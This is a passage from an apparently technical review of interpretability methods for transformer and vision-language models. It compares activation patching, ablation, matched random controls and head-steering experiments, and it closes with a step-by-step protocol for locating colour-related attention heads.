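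The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. In twelve further tests on GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between the score and each head's share of the repair was positive in eleven but averaged only 0.12. Gong and colleagues also removed the four main induction heads together with the ten highest-scoring heads in each of eight other text-only models, with up to 8 billion parameters. This did between 1.9 and 22.5 times as much damage to the continuation of repeated sequences as removing the four with ten random heads. Removing the groups chosen by AtP* did about as much damage on average (6.9 times the random figure, compared with 6.7 for the groups chosen by the score).

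A large drop in accuracy is also weak evidence that a method has found backup heads. In the GPT-2 experiments, removing the main heads and the documented backups left 71.4% of answers correct. Removing the main heads and eight heads chosen by AtP* left only 18.0% correct, yet none of those eight was a documented backup. The results from the eight models show that the chosen heads matter once the main heads are gone, but not that they took over the main heads' work.

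The experimenter must also supply the first group, because conditional co-ablation doesn't find it. If heads B and C can each replace A, the method misses both. Once A is gone, removing either B or C has no effect because the other remains, so neither head's score grows.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have applied conditional co-ablation to a multimodal model. The 21 promoting heads in Qwen 7B would be a natural starting group, because the model still gave about a third of its knowledge-based answers after they were removed. Testing the other 763 heads would take 1,528 passes over the prompts, about half a per cent of the number needed to test every pair of heads. The experimenter would still have to use the logit difference to check whether the heads identified this way supported or opposed the usual colour.

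### Splitting overlapping groups

Two ways of choosing heads often produce overlapping lists. If ablating the heads on each list lowers accuracy, the effect might come entirely from the heads they share. In *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, Park, Yu and colleagues (2026) therefore divided the lists into separate parts and ablated each part by itself.

Researchers studied how a vision-language model finds the relevant picture when the prompt contains several, as in "In the image that contains a sofa, is there a bottle?" They selected the 100 heads whose attention most reliably picked out the right picture and called these pointer heads. They also trained a small classifier on each head's output, selected the 100 heads whose classifiers best identified the right picture, and called these writer heads. In four models from the InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL families, the two groups shared only 35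 to 47 heads.

Park and colleagues then zeroed 5 to 30 heads at a time, taken from the shared, pointer-only or writer-only part. They zeroed these heads from the mention of the sofa to the end of the prompt. Averaged over the four models, removing ten or more shared heads lowered accuracy the most. Removing writer-only heads had about as little effect as removing random ones. The pattern was clearest in a fifth model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B. The table gives that model's change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with removing the same number of random heads. Each prompt had three pictures, and the intact model answered 74.1% of the questions correctly.

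| Heads removed | Shared | Pointer-only | Writer-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −14.4 | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| 10 | −19.3 | −8.3 | −0.3 |
| 30 | −21.0 | −13.6 | −1.7 |

Guessing yes or no would give about 50% accuracy, so removing ten shared heads takes away most of the accuracy the model could lose. The small further drop at 30 heads is therefore weak evidence about the other 20. The results also differ between models. In InternVL3.5-8B, when the prompt had five or more pictures, removing 25 or more pointer-only heads did at least as much harm as removing shared heads.

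Park and colleagues conclude that the heads that matter most both attend to the right picture and pass on information about it. The partition supports this, but it doesn't hold the strength of pointing constant. They removed shared heads in order of pointer rank, and in all four main models that order begins with the best pointer head. In InternVL3.5-8B, the first five shared heads rank 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 4th and 7th as pointers, while the first five pointer-only heads rank 5th, 6th, 12th, 13th and 15th. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore come from better pointing rather than writing. Comparing shared and pointer-only heads of similar rank would help separate the two.

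Removing each part separately also doesn't measure interactions between the parts. The writer-only heads could back up the shared heads and still show no effect in this experiment. An experimenter could test this by removing the shared heads first and then measuring the additional effect of removing the writer-only heads, as in conditional co-ablation.

### Generic damage from larger groups

Removing each additional head also does general damage to the model, so a larger drop in performance need not mean that the experimenter has found more of the mechanism. In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues removed the three main heads together with the heads that conditional co-ablation had ranked 9th to 16th. Accuracy fell to 55.2%, compared with 71.4% after removing the documented backups. But the removal also changed the model's predictions on unrelated text almost ten times as much (a divergence of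 0.86, against 0.09), so much of the additional loss in accuracy could come from general damage.

Head attribution removes far more of the model at once, and its weights measure each head's effect in a network that has lost three quarters of its connections to the image. Kim and colleagues limit the damage by replacing only the image keys and values, so every head can still process the text. But a head with a large weight may do little in the intact model, because the heads it could replace are all present there.

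A very large group of heads can be impossible to compare with a similar group of other heads. In the text-only model Pythia-2.8B, the community in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* contains 443 of the 1,024 heads. It includes more than half of the heads in 17 layers, so those layers have too few other heads for a control group of the same size.

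## What a drop in performance after ablation does not show

Suppose that zeroing the strawberry head makes the model answer "blue" to "What color is a strawberry usually?". This does not show that the head retrieves the usual colour. The head might only pass later layers the identity of the object, which they need to retrieve the colour. It might do something that every answer requires, such as helping the model to parse the question. Or it might contribute nothing to this answer, and zeroing it put later layers into a state that never occurred in training.

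In the last case, the drop comes from generic damage, which experimenters can estimate by disturbing other parts of the network in the same way. The other explanations require different tests, because in those cases the model does depend on the head.

### Comparing the chosen heads with random ones

In a matched random control, the experimenter draws as many heads as the set under test contains, from the same layers, leaving out the heads under test. Matching the layers matters because a disturbance in an early layer passes through more of the network than one in a late layer. The experimenter ablates the random set in the same way as the chosen one, repeats this with many random sets, and counts how many do at least as much damage. If $b$ of $R$ random sets do, then

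$$p = \frac{b+1}{R+1}$$

Huang used this method on GPT-2 small, with the task of completing a repeated four-word sequence. Huang selected the five heads whose removal, one at a time, most reduced the log-probability of the right word on 100 examples, then measured their effects on 100 new examples. The average drop was 0.412 nats, which cuts the word's probability by about a third. The average drop was 0.029 for random sets of five heads and 0.051 for random sets from the same layers. None of the 1,000 random sets of either kind reached 0.412, so $p$ was 0.001.

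These heads matter more for the task than other heads in their layers, but they may not be specific to copying. Removing them also lowered the log-probability of the right answers to addition problems by about 0.27 nats. The difference between the effects on the two tasks, 0.139, was larger than for most random sets of heads ($p = 0.078$), but it fell to 0.056 ($p = 0.274$) in a rerun with more examples. Addition is also a poor comparison task because GPT-2 small has 0% accuracy on it. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, removing the selected heads did affect copying significantly more than addition.

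A random control can also show that a test is uninformative. Stöhr and colleagues, studying spatial relations, found that ablating the 12 heads with the highest restoration scores had a drastic effect, while ablating 12 random heads did not. But when they kept a set of heads and ablated all the others, choosing the set by random ranking gave results similar to choosing it by restoration score. The sets large enough to restore the behaviour contained mostly the same heads whichever ranking they used.

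### One hundred heads chosen in twelve ways

Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, applied matched controls to "visual heads", which attend to the part of an image that a question refers to. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B strips of six pictures and ranked its heads by how much attention each gave to a target picture. They varied three parts of this procedure:

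- The question identified the picture by position ("What is happening in the N-th panel from the left?") or by content ("Find the truck.").
- They measured attention from the last token of the prompt, from the question's tokens, or from the tokens of the generated answer.
- The strips consisted of comic panels or photographs.

For each of the resulting twelve combinations, they selected the model's top 100 heads, about 9% of the total. Two random halves of the same data produced sets with at least 96 heads in common. Switching between comics and photographs left a median of 84 heads in common, changing the type of question left 55, and changing the tokens from which they measured attention left 49. Researchers who each claim to have found a model's visual heads may therefore have found quite different heads.

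To test whether the model needs the heads, Kadir and Sonntag used attention knockout. The model answered a multiple-choice question with four options, "Which of the following is shown in this image?", while they blocked all 100 heads from attending to the image. They did this with a matched image, which shows the right option, and with a mismatched image, which shows none of the options. The necessity score is

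$$N = (P_{\text{match}} - P'_{\text{match}}) - (P_{\text{mis}} - P'_{\text{mis}})$$

where $P$ is the probability of the right option before the knockout and $P'$ its probability afterwards. For one set of heads, the probability fell from 0.995 to 0.883 on matched images and rose from 0.217 to 0.230 on mismatched ones. The score is therefore $0.112 + 0.013$, or 0.125. The table gives the scores for all twelve sets, from a separate run.

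| Question identifies picture by | Attention measured from | Comics | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Last token | −0.009 | −0.002 |
| Position | Question | 0.043 | 0.036 |
| Position | Answer | 0.017 | 0.038 |
| Content | Last token | 0.002 | −0.002 |
| Content | Question | 0.116 | 0.126 |
| Content | Answer | 0.030 | 0.010 |

All four sets based on attention from the question's tokens scored higher than each of their 20 layer-matched random sets, but none of the four sets based on the last token did. But with only 20 random sets, $p$ cannot be lower than 1/21 (0.048), which is not significant after correction for twelve tests. Kadir and Sonntag therefore drew 250 random sets for each of the two highest-scoring combinations. The random sets averaged 0.002 and −0.001, and the chosen sets were 17.5 and 19.2 standard deviations above those averages. After correction, $p$ was 0.048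 for both.

### Was it generic damage?

Kadir and Sonntag point out that subtracting the change on mismatched images can't cancel generic damage, because the model is only guessing on those images and has almost no accuracy to lose. They therefore blocked attention to the image in five sets of heads where doing so seemed likely to cause generic damage, including three whole layers and a random selection of 400 heads. The resulting scores were at most 0.025.

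This control is less strict than it sounds, because random heads give the image only a sixth to a third as much of their attention as the chosen heads do. Blocking that attention may therefore disturb them less. Blocking the attention of most of these sets to text instead lowered the probability of the right answer on a text-based question by 0.23 to 0.78, so interfering with these heads can greatly affect the model's answers.

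The 100 heads that attend most to the image are a better comparison because blocking their attention to it should disturb them the most. They scored −0.002. Random sets matched to the chosen heads by layer and attention to the image did not explain the effect either. *Seen but Unsaid* used a related control when it retrained small sets of heads to compare two images. In three of four comparisons, heads selected only for a similar amount of attention between the images did about as well as random ones. In the fourth, they closed about 40% of the gap between random heads and the chosen ones.

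Kadir and Sonntag also compared two knockouts of the same heads. They showed the model a grid of four photographs and hid either the photograph with the right answer or one of the others from the heads. Both knockouts hid the same number of tokens, so generic damage should cancel in the comparison. The eight sets of heads based on the question's or answer's tokens scored between 0.18 and 0.38, out of a possible 0.716. The four sets based on the last token scored at most 0.007.

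Together, these controls make generic damage an unlikely explanation. They also suggest that the heads move information about the image into the text of the question. In the first test, blocking their attention to the image only from the tokens of the question and its options had the full effect, while blocking it only from the last token had none. The near-zero scores of the last-token sets are harder to interpret. If the question's tokens already hold the answer, heads that fetch it again at the last token could be redundant rather than inactive.

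The results vary between models. The best combination for photographs scored 0.054 in Qwen3-VL-4B and 0.029 in Qwen2-VL-7B. In Qwen2-VL-7B, one last-token set scored nearly as high, at 0.024. On a wider range of benchmarks, a last-token set in Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.223, about the same as the other sets.

### Redirecting the heads, and the trouble with one random draw

If visual heads determine which part of the image the model uses, making them attend to a different part should change the answer. Kadir and Sonntag tested this on a grid of four photographs by raising the heads' attention scores for one photograph and lowering them for the rest. They measured the probability of the correct option when the heads attended to the correct photograph, minus its probability when the heads attended to a wrong one.

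The set of heads with the highest necessity score, 0.126, had a steering score of 0.148, while its 20 layer-matched random sets averaged 0.147. None of the twelve sets steered the answer significantly better than random sets from the same layers ($p \geq 0.14$), and two pushed the model away from the photograph that their heads attended to.

The strength of the intervention may explain this. Kadir and Sonntag changed the attention scores by 10,000, the default in earlier work. A change that large makes a head attend only to the chosen photograph and take nothing from the text, which is far from its normal state. In a small pilot, they changed the scores by 3 instead. Two of the chosen sets had steering scores of 0.869 and 0.789, each higher than all five of its random sets, which averaged −0.103 and 0.204 respectively. Five random sets are too few to establish a difference, since $p$ cannot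 be lower than 1/6, but the pilot suggests that random heads may match the chosen ones only under extreme steering.

Comparing a chosen set with a single random set can also be misleading. Across 240 layer-matched random sets, the steering scores ranged from −0.34 to 0.84, so a chosen set with a score of 0.15 could look much better or worse than random, depending on which random set was drawn. Yet Kadir and Sonntag took their settings from two studies that each used only one random set. Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, used a random set of 100 heads to test steering, and Chanho Park and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, used a random set of 20 to test knockout.

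A single random draw can be enough. The necessity scores of the 250 random sets had a standard deviation of only 0.007, so almost any one of them would have led to the same conclusion. But an experimenter has to draw several sets to find out how much they vary. Kadir and Sonntag used only one random draw per set in their comparisons on the wider range of benchmarks, so those results are less certain than those of the main experiment.

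### A conflicting result on captions

The near-zero score for the heads that attend most to the image seems to conflict with *Process then Retrieve*, which ranked the heads of PaliGemma-3B by average attention to image tokens and suppressed the highest-ranked ones. A second vision-language model judged whether the captions and answers were right.

| Heads suppressed | Accurate captions | Accurate answers to questions |
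|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 68% |
| 5 | 81% | 72% |
| 10 | 78% | 72% |
| 20 | 66% | 68% |

The captions got worse, but the answers to questions were as accurate with 20 heads suppressed as with none. The study used 100 to 200 samples. With 100 samples, each percentage has a standard error of about 4 or 5 points, so only the fall to 66% is clearly larger than sampling error.

The task probably explains part of the conflict, because suppressing the same heads in the same model harmed captions but not answers. A caption must cover much of the picture in many words, and the model may need the image again for each part. Kadir and Sonntag's multiple-choice question needs only a one-letter answer. Similarly, Osaka and colleagues found that blocking attention from generated tokens to the image affected step-by-step reasoning but not immediate answers.

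The interventions may also differ, since Kadir and Sonntag used knockout and *Process then Retrieve* does not specify how it suppressed the heads. If it removed their whole output, the captions could have become worse because the model lost information the heads took from the text. Twenty heads are also a larger share of PaliGemma-3B, about 14% of its 144 heads.

The most important difference is that *Process then Retrieve* reports no control with random heads. Suppressing any 20 heads might have lowered caption accuracy to 66%. The study describes its results as causal evidence about vision heads, but they show only that captions got worse when those heads were suppressed. To resolve the conflict, an experimenter could block only those heads' attention to the image in PaliGemma-3B, do the same for many layer-matched random sets of heads, and compare the captions.

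### Components that many tasks need

A matched random control can rule out generic damage, but it can't show that a component is specific to a task. Ablating a component that every task needs will do more damage than ablating a random one, whichever task is tested. Li and Subramani demonstrate this on six tasks in text-only models. On average, the circuits found by their main method had clearly positive necessity scores, which already subtract the damage from ablating random components.

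They then compared the drop in a task's accuracy after removing its own circuit with the average drop after removing the other five tasks' circuits. The difference was only 0.7 percentage points, or 5.4 points for circuits found by a second method. Mean ablation gave similar results (1.6 and 6.9 points), so ablating with zeros does not explain the lack of specificity.

The circuits were so unspecific largely because they shared many components. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six circuits contained the same 17 components (14 MLP sublayers and 3 attention heads). One of these heads was an attention sink, giving 76% of its attention to the beginning-of-text token whatever the task. An experimenter who tested only addition could find that removing these 17 components ruins addition and wrongly conclude that they add numbers.

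Some of this overlap follows from the size of the circuits. In Gemma 2 2B, the main method typically selected 20 to 24 of the model's 26 MLP sublayers for each example, and removing nearly all of them would probably ruin any task. The result is therefore weaker evidence about small sets of heads, such as the promoting heads found by Lietzow and colleagues. But even components in one task's circuit and not in another's were mostly not specific to that task. The exception was addition, where removing the components that set its circuit apart from others eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

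Circuits made of single neurons were much more specific, with differences of 29.4 and 26.8 points for the two methods. However, they varied from one example to the next, and the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples typically made up only about 4% of the circuit for any one example. Such a circuit may be specific to addition but cover little of what the model does on a particular sum.

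### Needed for a task, but for what?

A component that matters mainly for one task does not necessarily perform the operation that task requires. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested this in three text-only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks covered arithmetic, comparisons, properties of numbers, dates and clock times, with factual recall as a control. Quirke selected heads whose removal harmed one kind of task more than the others, and found a clearly selective set of five in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task. A simple classifier could identify the kind of task from these heads' outputs with 76% to 93% accuracy.

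Quirke ran two further tests. The repair test ablates a head and restores its original activation at some positions in the same prompt. The transfer test copies the activation into a prompt for a different operation to see whether the answer changes accordingly.

The clearest example concerns clock times in Qwen2.5-7B. Removing the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats, compared with at most 0.486 for other kinds of task. The leading head was head 0 in layer 0, and restoring its activation over the prompt reversed 82% of the drop caused by ablating it. Quirke then copied its activation from a prompt about adding hours into one about subtracting them. This raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.209 nats, which makes it look as if the head carried the instruction to add.

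The control contradicts this. When both prompts asked for the same operation, copying the activation raised the log-probability of the donor prompt's answer by even more (1.338 nats). It also raised the log-probabilities of other candidate answers, including some in an impossible format. The head seems to carry general information about the prompt rather than the choice between adding and subtracting. This is unsurprising, because a head in layer 0 can only combine the initial vectors of the tokens.

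The other transfer tests also failed. In Llama 3 8B, removing one head hurt performance on questions about digits, and restoring it over the prompt repaired all the damage. But copying the head's activation into another prompt changed the log-probability of the donor prompt's answer by only 0.001. Quirke lists eight heads or sets of heads where restoring them over the prompt repaired most of the damage, and none of them transferred the operation.

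Head 12 in layer 23 of Qwen2.5-7B seemed specific to arithmetic but turned out not to be. Removing it affected the log-probability of arithmetic answers more than that of other answers. But when Quirke counted wrong answers on a larger set of prompts, the loss of accuracy was 9.2% on arithmetic and as much as 10.0% on control tasks, mostly clock times.

The repair test adds little evidence about a head's role. Restoring the activation at every position must undo the ablation exactly, whatever the head does. Restoring it at only some positions shows where the model depends on the head, but not what the head contributes. The transfer test is less informative when it fails than when it succeeds, because the second prompt still contains its own instruction. Other heads can use that instruction, so changing one head might have no effect even if that head carries the operation.

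To check whether the method could detect a transferable instruction, Quirke added a vector known to represent a task. This raised Qwen's success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt did not specify the task, but had no effect when the prompt gave the opposite instruction. Quirke therefore does not conclude that the selected heads lack the operation. The full transfer test also covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, not counting factual recall.

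A transfer test could help identify what the strawberry head carries. An experimenter could copy the head's output on "What color is a strawberry usually?" into the model's run on "What color is this banana here?", asked about a picture of a blue banana. The answer should move towards "yellow" if the head carries a request for the usual colour, and towards "red" if it carries the colour of strawberries. Ablating the head on the strawberry question could produce the same drop in performance in both cases.

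## Using patching and ablation together

Researchers disagree about whether to trust patching or ablation more. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching over ablation in most situations, partly because researchers can control what the experiment traces by choosing the inputs, as in their Colosseum example. They also note that a patched activation comes from a real run on a similar input, so it tends to disturb the model less than zeros or an average would.

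*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* takes the opposing view, that patching alone can't show whether the working model relies on a component. It reports a review of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers, and readers could take about half of those claims to mean more than the experiments showed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) asks for four results before accepting that a circuit explains a behaviour: patching should restore the behaviour, ablation should destroy it, a simpler replacement circuit should preserve it, and the effect should carry over to new examples.

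The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching in both directions, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* endorses this. The remaining dispute is whether noising adequately tests necessity, since it misses components that play the same role on both inputs. Patching is therefore better for finding what distinguishes two questions, but showing that the model can't do without a component also requires ablation. The concern that ablation produces unnatural activations also depends on the model, since zeros are close to the average activation in several newer text models.

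### Finding heads and then rescaling them

*V-SEAM* (Wang, Hu and Jiang, 2025) used patching to study layers and ablation to study attention heads. For 12,647 yes/no questions about photographs, the researchers edited only the part of the photograph that the question was about, for example by recolouring one object. For patching, they kept the cases that a model answered correctly with the original photograph and wrongly with the edited one. The results suggested that LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP-7B process the image in layers 0 to 5, combine it with the question in layers 6 to 15, and focus on the question in later layers.

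They didn't patch individual heads, because it would take too much compute and because they thought patching might miss heads that harm the answer. The second reason is weak, since a harmful head can have a negative restoration score. Instead, they replaced each head's output with the average output of the other heads in its layer. This is an unusual form of ablation, because the average still depends on the current input. The model also multiplies the average by a matrix that training fitted to the replaced head's own outputs.

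Wang and colleagues called a head positive if masking it made the right answer less likely on questions the model had got right, and negative if masking it made the right answer more likely on questions the model had got wrong. They then either removed ten heads of either kind or rescaled both kinds, amplifying the positive heads' outputs and shrinking the negative heads' outputs. The table gives average accuracy.

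| Change | LLaVA-1.5-7B | InstructBLIP-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 87.0% |
| Ten positive heads removed | 82.3% | 82.3% |
| Ten random heads removed | 84.6% | 87.3% |
| Ten negative heads removed | 88.5% | 90.9% |
| Positive and negative heads rescaled | 89.5% | 91.7% |

Generic damage rarely makes a model more accurate, so the improvements are good evidence that the negative heads were pushing the model away from the right answer. Removing these heads accounts for about four fifths of the gain from rescaling. But patching did little to locate them. The three negative heads that recurred for every kind of question in LLaVA are in its last three layers, well after the layers where patching suggested that the model combines the image and the question.

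The gains were also smaller on new data. Rescaling improved LLaVA's accuracy by only 0.8 to 1.8 percentage points on POPE, a separate set of questions about whether an object is present. The model recognised about 80% of the objects that were there, up from 77%, so part of the improvement may be because it became more likely to answer "yes". That wouldn't explain all of the improvement, because accuracy also rose on a set of open-ended questions.

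*Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, 2026) tests the sufficiency and necessity of features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. At layer 21 of Qwen3-VL-8B, Zhou picked one set of features that were more active on one type of reasoning question than on others, and a second set that distinguished reasoning from captioning. To test sufficiency, Zhou doubled the first set's activity at the image positions, which raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.0 points. To test necessity, Zhou then set those features to zero, which changed 57.0% of the model's decisions. Zeroing both sets changed 77.0%.

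The ablation result is much larger, but it includes every changed answer, whether right or wrong. Zhou used shuffled feature sets as a control for the scaling experiments, and the ablation needs a similar control to show how much of the 57% is generic damage. Some damage may come from the autoencoder itself. At layer 10, multiplying the features by 1, which should change nothing, lowered accuracy by 16 points and changed a third of the answers. The problem is probably smaller at layer 21, where even doubling the features changed only about 11% of answers.

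Doubling the features also doesn't test sufficiency in the usual sense, because they were already active. The small gain mainly shows that the model could use them slightly better when they were stronger.

Stöhr and colleagues ranked heads by patching, used mean ablation to decide how many mattered, and then steered those heads. They looked for the smallest group of heads whose removal eliminated at least 90% of the logit difference on questions about spatial relations. The median group size was one head in the Gemma model, seven in Ministral and twelve in InternVL. When they instead kept a group and ablated all the other heads, the group had to contain 71% to 100% of the heads to preserve more than half of the logit difference. A few heads were therefore necessary to produce the answer, but they were not sufficient without most of the others.

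To steer a head, they found the direction $v$ along which its output differs most clearly between opposite answers, such as "left" and "right". They then changed the output $h$ to

$$h + \alpha \langle h - \mu, v \rangle v$$

where $\mu$ is the head's average output. With their setting of $\alpha = 2.75$, a head that leaned towards "left" leaned 3.75 times as far in that direction. Average accuracy rose by 7.9 points in Gemma, 6.5 in Ministral and 1.4 in InternVL, which had little room to improve because it already scored 96.5%. Steering the same number of random heads did not reproduce the gains. Steering adds to the evidence from ablation because it shows that the heads' outputs lean towards the right answer often enough for amplification to help.

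Liu and colleagues tested the sublayers that patching had linked to hallucination by scaling down their outputs. They chose the scaling strength on 100 questions and measured the effect on 400 others. Hallucinations fell by up to 76%, and accuracy fell by no more than two points. Checking accuracy matters because a model that always answered "no" would never hallucinate an object.

### One score for removal and recovery

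Most studies report patching and ablation results separately. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) combined the two into one score in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* and used it to choose heads in Pythia-410M, a text-only model with 384 heads. Each prompt contained 200 symbols, each B or C, followed by 50 As and a fixed cue. They measured the model's preference between two answer words, such as "various" and "successful". Neither word was a correct answer, so the experiment measured the model's response to the symbols rather than its performance on a task.

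Let $\Delta$ be the change in the logit difference when the number of Bs rises from 50 to 150. Li and colleagues call this the count effect. They tested a set of heads $H$ at the last position in two ways. For ablation, they replaced the heads' outputs with zeros in both conditions and measured the count effect that remained, $\Delta_{\text{abl}}$. For patching, they replaced the outputs with the heads' average outputs from the other condition and measured $\Gamma$, how far the logit difference moved towards that condition. The two scores are

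$$\text{removal}(H) = 1 - \frac{|\Delta_{\text{abl}}(H)|}{|\Delta|}, \qquad \text{recovery}(H) = 1 - \frac{|\Delta - \Gamma(H)|}{|\Delta|}$$

Recovery is averaged over the two patching directions, and the joint score is the average of removal and recovery. Suppose the count effect is 2 and ablation cuts it to 0.5. The removal score is then 0.75. If patching moves the logit difference by 1.6, the recovery score is 0.8. Moving it by 2.4 also gives 0.8, because the formula penalizes overshooting, whereas an ordinary restoration score would be 1.2.

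Measuring removal this way resolves much of the disagreement in the example of three strawberry heads, where patching one head flipped the answer but zeroing it did not. The logit difference was 3.5 on the "usually" question and −1 on the "here" question, so $\Delta$ is 4.5. Zeroing one head changes these values to 2.5 and −0.5, which reduces the effect from 4.5 to 3, so the removal score is one third. Patching the head moves the logit difference by 1.5, so the recovery score is also one third.

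The two scores always agree in an additive model, because anything a head contributes equally to both inputs cancels out. A gap between them therefore shows that the heads interact with the rest of the network, for example because other components compensate for the ablation. But the removal score may not show which answer changed. In the earlier comparison of an override with a switch, zeroing the heads gives removal scores of 0.63 and 0.75, and only the separate logit differences show which model is the override and which is the switch.

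### Searching for the best set of heads

Li and colleagues could not test every possible set of heads, so they first ranked all the heads by how much their direct contribution to the logit difference changed between the two conditions, and kept 192. They tested these one at a time and kept 48. Even 48 heads can form about 70 billion sets of twelve, so they used a greedy search, which adds whichever head most improves the joint score of the set so far. Building a set of twelve this way takes only 510 trials. They aimed for a removal score of at least 0.85 and a recovery score of at least 0.70.

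They ran the search separately for four orderings of the symbols. Each pair of figures in the table is a removal score followed by a recovery score. Ranking by sensitivity gives the same number of heads without using the joint score, and the random sets match the chosen heads by layer. The recovery scores for the random sets cover only one patching direction.

| Order of symbols | Count effect | Heads | Joint search | Sensitivity ranking | Random sets |
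|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Bs first | 0.239 | 1 | 0.906 / 0.974 | 0.920 / 0.960 | 0.020 / 0.048 |
| All Cs first | 1.965 | 12 | 0.655 / 0.759 | 0.704 / 0.648 | 0.043 / 0.075 |
| Alternating | 1.659 | 3 | 0.916 / 0.914 | 0.934 / 0.831 | 0.061 / 0.051 |
| Random | 3.184 | about 7 | 0.866 / 0.823 | 0.895 / 0.716 | 0.069 / 0.061 |

In the last three rows, the joint search gains 0.08 to 0.11 in recovery and loses 0.02 to 0.05 in removal. The improvement is modest, and both methods meet the two targets in the same three orderings. When the two scores are added together, ranking the heads by single-head patching in one direction does worse than either method in all four orderings. This supports using both tests to choose heads, though evaluating heads as a set also has an advantage over ranking them individually.

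The joint search fell short of the removal target when all the Cs came first, even with twelve heads. Recovery was about 0.10 higher than removal, as we would expect if other components maintained part of the effect after the ablation. Zero ablation might also have disturbed later layers.

Li and colleagues then kept the chosen heads the same and changed the test. With new numbers of Bs and Cs, average removal scores were between 0.61 and 0.84, and recovery scores between 0.69 and 0.87. In a separate check with eight different replacement methods, the lowest removal score for any ordering was 0.52. But heads chosen for one ordering often failed on another. With eight heads per set, recovery on a different ordering ranged from −0.84 to 0.89, so these heads are not a general mechanism for counting symbols.

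They also tested whether heads chosen on symbolic yes/no prompts matter for ordinary sentences. The model read sixteen reports, such as "the item is open" or "the item is not closed", and said whether one state had more support than the other. It was right 77.2% of the time. Zeroing eight of the symbolically chosen heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 points, compared with 15.2 for heads chosen on the reports and 0.8 for random sets. The symbolically chosen heads therefore affect the new task, but they may help to produce "yes" and "no" instead of weighing the reports.

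### Reading the four possible outcomes

Patching and ablating the same component gives one of four combinations of results, each with more than one possible explanation.

| Patching | Ablation | Possible readings | Next experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | Effect | The component carries information that differs between the inputs, and the model depends on it. It may only pass on what an earlier component computed. | Compare with matched random sets, then copy its output into a different question |
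| Effect | No effect | Other components cover the loss, the replacement value is close to the normal output, or the patch adds support that the component doesn't normally give | Measure the logit difference, then ablate groups |
| No effect | Effect | The component does the same work on both inputs, it needs a partner that the patch left unchanged, or the ablation caused generic damage | Patch in the other direction, change the contrast, and compare with random sets |
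| No effect | No effect | The component plays no part, it acts at other positions, or it is a backup that stays idle until another component fails | Test other positions, then ablate it after removing the known heads |

The TabPFN head that Gupta and colleagues found in layer 6 belongs in the second row. If redundancy is the likely reason for such a result, researchers can use Gong and colleagues' conditional co-ablation method to look for the components that take over.

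*Beyond Importance* (2026), a study of text-only models, found that incorrect content can be much more disruptive than missing content, as with the three strawberry heads. It also found that a component's role can change from one task to another, so its place in the table applies only to a particular task and contrast.

The last row is the weakest basis for a conclusion. *Beyond Importance* suggests that components with neither kind of effect are good candidates for removal when shrinking a model. That is reasonable if the experimenter removes them together and checks performance again, because two components that seem to do nothing when tested one at a time may be able to replace each other.

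### A protocol for a vision-language model

The following protocol tests which heads make a model answer "red" or "blue" about a recoloured strawberry and similar objects. It assumes that the model has 832 heads, as the Ministral model does, and that each answer is a single token, so each measurement takes one forward pass. The experimenter uses 100 pairs of questions to choose heads and keeps another 100 for the final test.

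| Step | Forward passes | Error it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Run 400 candidate pairs and keep 200 that the model answers correctly | 800 | Looking for a choice that the model doesn't make |
| Patch every head in both directions | 166,400 | Missing heads that need a partner or have a substitute |
| Zero every head, then mean-ablate the 40 with the largest effects | 174,400 | Missing work common to both questions, or trusting one replacement value |
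| Patch and ablate groups of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 heads | 3,600 | Overlooking redundancy |
| Ablate 100 random sets matched to the chosen group | 20,000 | Mistaking generic damage for a specific role |
| Restore the chosen heads after ablating them | 3,400 | Mistaking the loss of any signal for the loss of particular content |
| Repeat the group tests and random controls on the other 100 pairs | 20,600 | Choosing heads that matter only for the first images |

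In the first step, both questions in a pair use the same picture, and the model must answer "red" to one and "blue" to the other without any intervention. The experimenter should report how many pairs fail this test, because the results will not apply to them. Finding the heads that read the colour from the picture requires a second contrast that changes the picture and keeps the question fixed, which means repeating most of the computation.

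The second step tests 832 heads on 100 pairs in two directions, which takes 166,400 runs. It uses the logit difference as its metric, and it includes both directions because Lietzow and colleagues got very different results from the two.

The third step starts with zeros because a mean over equal numbers of the two questions would act much like a weaker patch. If replacing a head's output with zeros has an effect but replacing it with the mean does not, either the head's average output is useful or the zeros themselves caused the damage. For large effects, the choice of replacement value may make little difference. *Through the Looking Glass* found that results agreed closely across replacement values, and explains that a large contribution disappears whichever value replaces it.

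For the group tests, the experimenter adds heads in order of their effects, then ablates and patches each group. Patching tests whether the group is sufficient. Testing several sizes matters because a larger group can have a different effect, not just a stronger one. In a small network that Khemais trained to look up keys and values, adding a component to an ablated set reversed which of two answers survived, though for only two of the 60 pairs of inputs tested.

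Suppose the tests identify a group of eight heads. The experimenter then ablates 100 random sets of eight heads, drawn from the same layers, on both questions. If none does as much damage as the chosen group, $p$ is 1/101, or about 0.01. The experimenter must use the same replacement value for the chosen and random heads, because otherwise the comparison would mix the effect of which heads were ablated with the effect of the replacement value.

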